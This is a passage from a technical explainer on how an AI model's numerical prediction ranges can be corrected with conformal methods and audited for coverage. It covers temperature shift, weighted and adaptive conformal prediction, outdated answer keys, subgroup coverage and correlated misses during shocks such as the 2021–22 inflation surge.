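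Health statistics provide rougher evidence of how coverage falls as forecasts extend further ahead. In *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Hypertension Prevalence and Mean Total Cholesterol in Chinese Men*, 80% intervals for hypertension prevalence contained the true value 54.5% of the time one year ahead, 43.8% two years ahead and 23.3% five years ahead. These rates come from only five to nine forecast dates, and the one-year result includes more forecasting methods than the other two.

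In the FermiEval paper, Epstein and colleagues write that the guarantee is "unaffected by model miscalibration, temperature choice, or distributional shape". "Distributional shape" means the form of the distribution, such as a bell curve or a lopsided curve, not *distribution shift*, which is a change in the distribution between calibration and use. The same passage assumes exchangeability, which a shift violates.

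A developer can choose any temperature but has to keep it the same after calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested the effect of changing the temperature and the numerical precision of the models' weights. They used eight small language models and multiple-choice questions, for which the method gives a set of possible answers instead of a range. In one comparison on the MMLU-Pro test, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case, although the questions and the trained models were the same.

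The effect varied a lot between models and tests, and some mismatches made coverage too high. Still, the result suggests that developers should recalibrate after any change to an assistant's model or settings. If the settings vary in use, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calculating a correction for each and always applying the largest. This keeps coverage at or above the target for every setting but makes the ranges wider.

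### Separate corrections for different ages and quantities

A developer can also calculate separate corrections for groups of questions, such as one for year-old population figures and another for three-year-old wage figures. A single correction isn't enough because it can achieve the intended coverage overall while failing for some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which 90% of people belong to group A and the rest belong to group B. If the ranges always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%.

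Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested 90% intervals for hourly British electricity prices over a full year. A neural network's intervals contained only 12% of prices above £200 per megawatt-hour. A single conformal correction raised their overall coverage to the 90% target, but their coverage of these high prices rose only to 19%. Another model's intervals contained 89.3% of all prices, the closest of any model to the target, but only 6% of the high prices.

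Separate corrections for high and low prices would not have been possible, because nobody knows in advance which hours will have a price spike. The groups have to depend on something the assistant knows when the user asks, such as the type of quantity, the country or the age of the figure. Better forecasts did help, since combining three models raised coverage of the high prices to 65% without widening the intervals.

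Separate corrections need many more questions. Ten types of quantity and five age bands make 50 groups, so even 100 questions per group would require 5,000 questions. A developer with fewer questions could divide each error by the typical error that the earlier widening formula gives for that quantity and age, then calculate a single correction from all the ratios. The resulting ranges would widen with age even if some groups had few questions. Nobody appears to have tested this on an assistant, and it would work only as well as the formula estimates trend and volatility.

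### Weighted conformal prediction

Sometimes the calibration questions cover the right kinds of figures but in the wrong proportions. Suppose 160 of 200 calibration questions concern one-year-old figures and 40 concern three-year-old ones, while users ask about both equally often. *Weighted conformal prediction* weights each calibration question by the share of users' questions about figures of that age, divided by the share of calibration questions about them. The weights here are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the newer figures and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the older ones. The method then takes the quantile of the weighted distances.

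Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested this on measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Coverage fell from 90.2% on ordinary test data to 82.2% when they changed the mix of test cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%, but they knew the correct weights because they had created the change themselves. A developer would have to estimate the weights from what users ask.

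Weighting also makes the sample less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use this formula for the effective number of questions:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example above, the 200 questions count as only 128. If the calibration set had contained no three-year-old figures, no weighting could have made up for their absence.

The method also assumes that similar questions still have similar errors, but a war or a new counting method can change those errors. Barber and colleagues therefore give more weight to calibration questions whose answers became known recently. In their electricity experiment, each observation counted 1% less than the one after it. Coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, and the intervals became about 7% wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in the prediction model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower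 than the original ones.

They also prove a limit on how much coverage the weighted method can lose:

loss of coverage ≤ sum of (*w* × *δ*) / (1 + sum of *w*)

Here *w* is a calibration question's weight, and *δ* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the probabilities change if that question swaps places with the new one. If errors changed abruptly *k* observations ago and have been stable since, the loss is at most 0.99 to the power of *k* with the weights from the experiment. Just after the change, this limit is close to 100 percentage points, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. The limit falls to 37 points after 100 new observations and 5 points after 300.

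### Adaptive conformal inference

The adaptive method adjusts the correction each time an answer becomes known. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the rule

*a*(next) = *a*(now) + *γ* × (*a* − miss)

where *a* is the target share of misses, 0.1 for 90% ranges, and miss is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 if it didn't. The method then widens the next range by the quantile of past distances at level 1 − *a*(next). The step size *γ* controls how fast it reacts.

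Gibbs and Candès set *γ* to 0.005. A miss then lowers *a*(next) by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. After ten misses in a row from a starting value of 0.1, the method would use the 94.5% quantile instead of the 90% one.

They tested the rule on how much share prices fluctuate from day to day. They examined twelve shares and show four for which a fixed correction clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage over two-year periods close to 90% for all twelve.

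The method comes with a guarantee that holds however the data change. After *N* questions, starting from 0.1,

|share of misses − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + *γ*) / (*N* × *γ*)

With a step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/*N*. After 200 questions, it is 0.905, which is uninformative because the share of misses cannot differ from 0.1 by more than 0.9. It takes about 9,000 questions to guarantee coverage within two percentage points of 90%.

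*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the whole stream of questions. It doesn't ensure that the ranges are right for prices and populations separately, or in any particular month. A follow-up by Gibbs and Candès (2022), *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discusses a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the rule may alternate between ranges that are too wide and too narrow, so that the errors cancel out. The best step size depends on how fast the world is changing, which nobody knows in advance, so the follow-up's version of the rule runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have done well recently.

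The adaptive method needs the correct answers soon after the assistant gives its ranges, so it suits prices and exchange rates better than annual statistics. A question in December 2026 about the population at the end of the month may not have an official answer until the middle of 2027. By then, the assistant will have given many more ranges with the old correction. Population figures for a whole region may also come out at once, so the method would make many updates together and then none for a year.

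### Fixing the right answers before an audit

Developers and outside testers should keep checking whether an assistant's ranges contain the truth, whether or not they have corrected them. For each question, they need to record what counts as the truth and under what conditions the model answered. An entry for Portugal could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many people lived in Portugal on 31 December 2025? |
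| True value | 11,424,031 |
| Vintage | First release, June 2026 |
| Definition | Residents, as counted by INE from administrative records |
| Age of the last figure the model could know | 12 months (end of 2024) |
| Conditions | Model version, prompt, temperature, no web search |

Without the vintage and definition, a tester could use another published figure for Portugal and reach a different verdict on the same range.

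Answer keys also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular tests of factual knowledge, released between 2017 and 2023, against information on the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers change over time, 24 to 64% of the listed answers were outdated. One test still listed China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

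When an answer key is outdated, models lose marks for correct, up-to-date answers. In the same study, eight small models from 2023 and 2024 lost marks this way on 8 to 24% of these questions, depending on the model and the test. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five tests. These figures are approximate because the researchers found the current answers with an automated search, which was about 90% accurate when people checked a sample.

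An outdated answer key can also reward a model for giving outdated ranges. A range of 10.6 to 10.9 million for Portugal's population at the end of 2024 counts as a hit if the key has the old count of 10.75 million, but as a miss if it has the revised count of 11.39 million. A developer who uses the old key to calibrate ranges for today's values will correct them too little. Naming the data vintage in each question avoids this.

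### Coverage by age, type, size and country

An audit should report coverage and the interval score separately by the figure's age, the type of quantity, the size of the number and the country, because overall results can conceal large differences between these groups. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* (2005) compared 200 intervals for the number of cancer cases in the five Nordic countries with the actual numbers ten years later. The nominal 95% intervals contained the actual number 52% of the time overall, but 88% of the time for Iceland and 25% for Sweden.

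Size explains much of that difference. Coverage was 84% for the quarter of the forecasts with the fewest cases and 26% for the quarter with the most. Chance variation makes an interval wide when there are few cases, which probably left room for errors in the trend, but the interval narrows as cases increase, until even a small error in the trend can put the result outside it. An assistant could have a similar problem with large countries, whose statistics look precise. Sweden is also the most populous of the five, so an audit should compare countries at similar sizes before concluding that a model has better information about one country than another.

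Testers should define size in a fixed unit and calculate interval scores on logarithms, for the reasons given earlier. They should also report how many questions the model declined, because a model that answers only easy questions can look well calibrated.

### How much coverage varies by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely score exactly 90% in an audit. If the questions are independent, the typical chance error in the measured coverage is

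√(0.9 × 0.1 / number of questions)

With 200 questions, this is 2.1 percentage points, and about 95% of results should fall within twice that distance of 90%. For other numbers of questions, the expected results are:

| Questions | Coverage to expect from a calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80 to 100% |
| 50 | 82 to 98% |
| 200 | 86 to 94% |
| 1,000 | 88 to 92% |

An audit of 200 questions can easily detect a model with 70% coverage, but it can't reliably distinguish 88% from 90%. If the tester splits the questions into ten groups of 20, 80% coverage in one group is within the expected range. With many groups, a few will fall outside that range by chance.

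The uncertainty is larger for corrected ranges because the correction comes from a limited sample. If a developer calibrates on 200 questions and tests on another 200, coverage between about 84% and 96% is consistent with a method that works as intended.

### When one shock causes many misses

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and economic statistics often aren't. In 2021 and 2022, inflation rose in many countries at once, and professional forecasters, including those at the IMF, repeatedly underestimated it (Koch and Noureldin, *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge*, 2023). Koch and Noureldin's working paper, *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (2023), examined the IMF's forecasts for a large group of economies and found a bias that worsened before it eased. The forecasts also responded too slowly to new information.

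An assistant with the same blind spot would miss inflation in dozens of countries for a single reason. Suppose its 90% ranges miss 4.4% of the time in calm years and 60% of the time in a shock year, which comes once a decade. Over the long run, they miss about 10% of the time, so the assistant is calibrated. But an audit would measure coverage of about 96% in a calm year and 40% in a shock year.

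Survey statisticians use a simple formula for samples with related answers:

effective number = number of questions / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of questions that share a year, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With 40 countries, five years and a correlation of 0.2, 200 questions provide only as much information as about 23 independent ones. A calibrated model's coverage could then plausibly fall between about 78 and 100%. With 10 countries and 20 years, 200 questions would provide as much information as about 71 independent ones. Testers can also estimate the uncertainty in coverage by resampling whole years instead of single questions. A large data revision can also make misses correlated, as a shared year does.

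A calibration set from calm years also makes corrections too small. *Who Saw It Coming?* attributes the failure to forecast American inflation in 2021 mainly to data dominated by decades of stability. Adjustments based on the 1970s closed much of the gap and improved forecasts of eight other price indices. But the adjustments came after the event, when it was clear which past decade was relevant.

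Developers could test older models, whose training data end before the 2021 inflation surge, on that surge. Measuring how far those models' ranges miss would help developers decide how much to widen a newer model's inflation ranges. They can't just add inflation figures from the 1970s to the newer model's calibration set, because the model may recall them.
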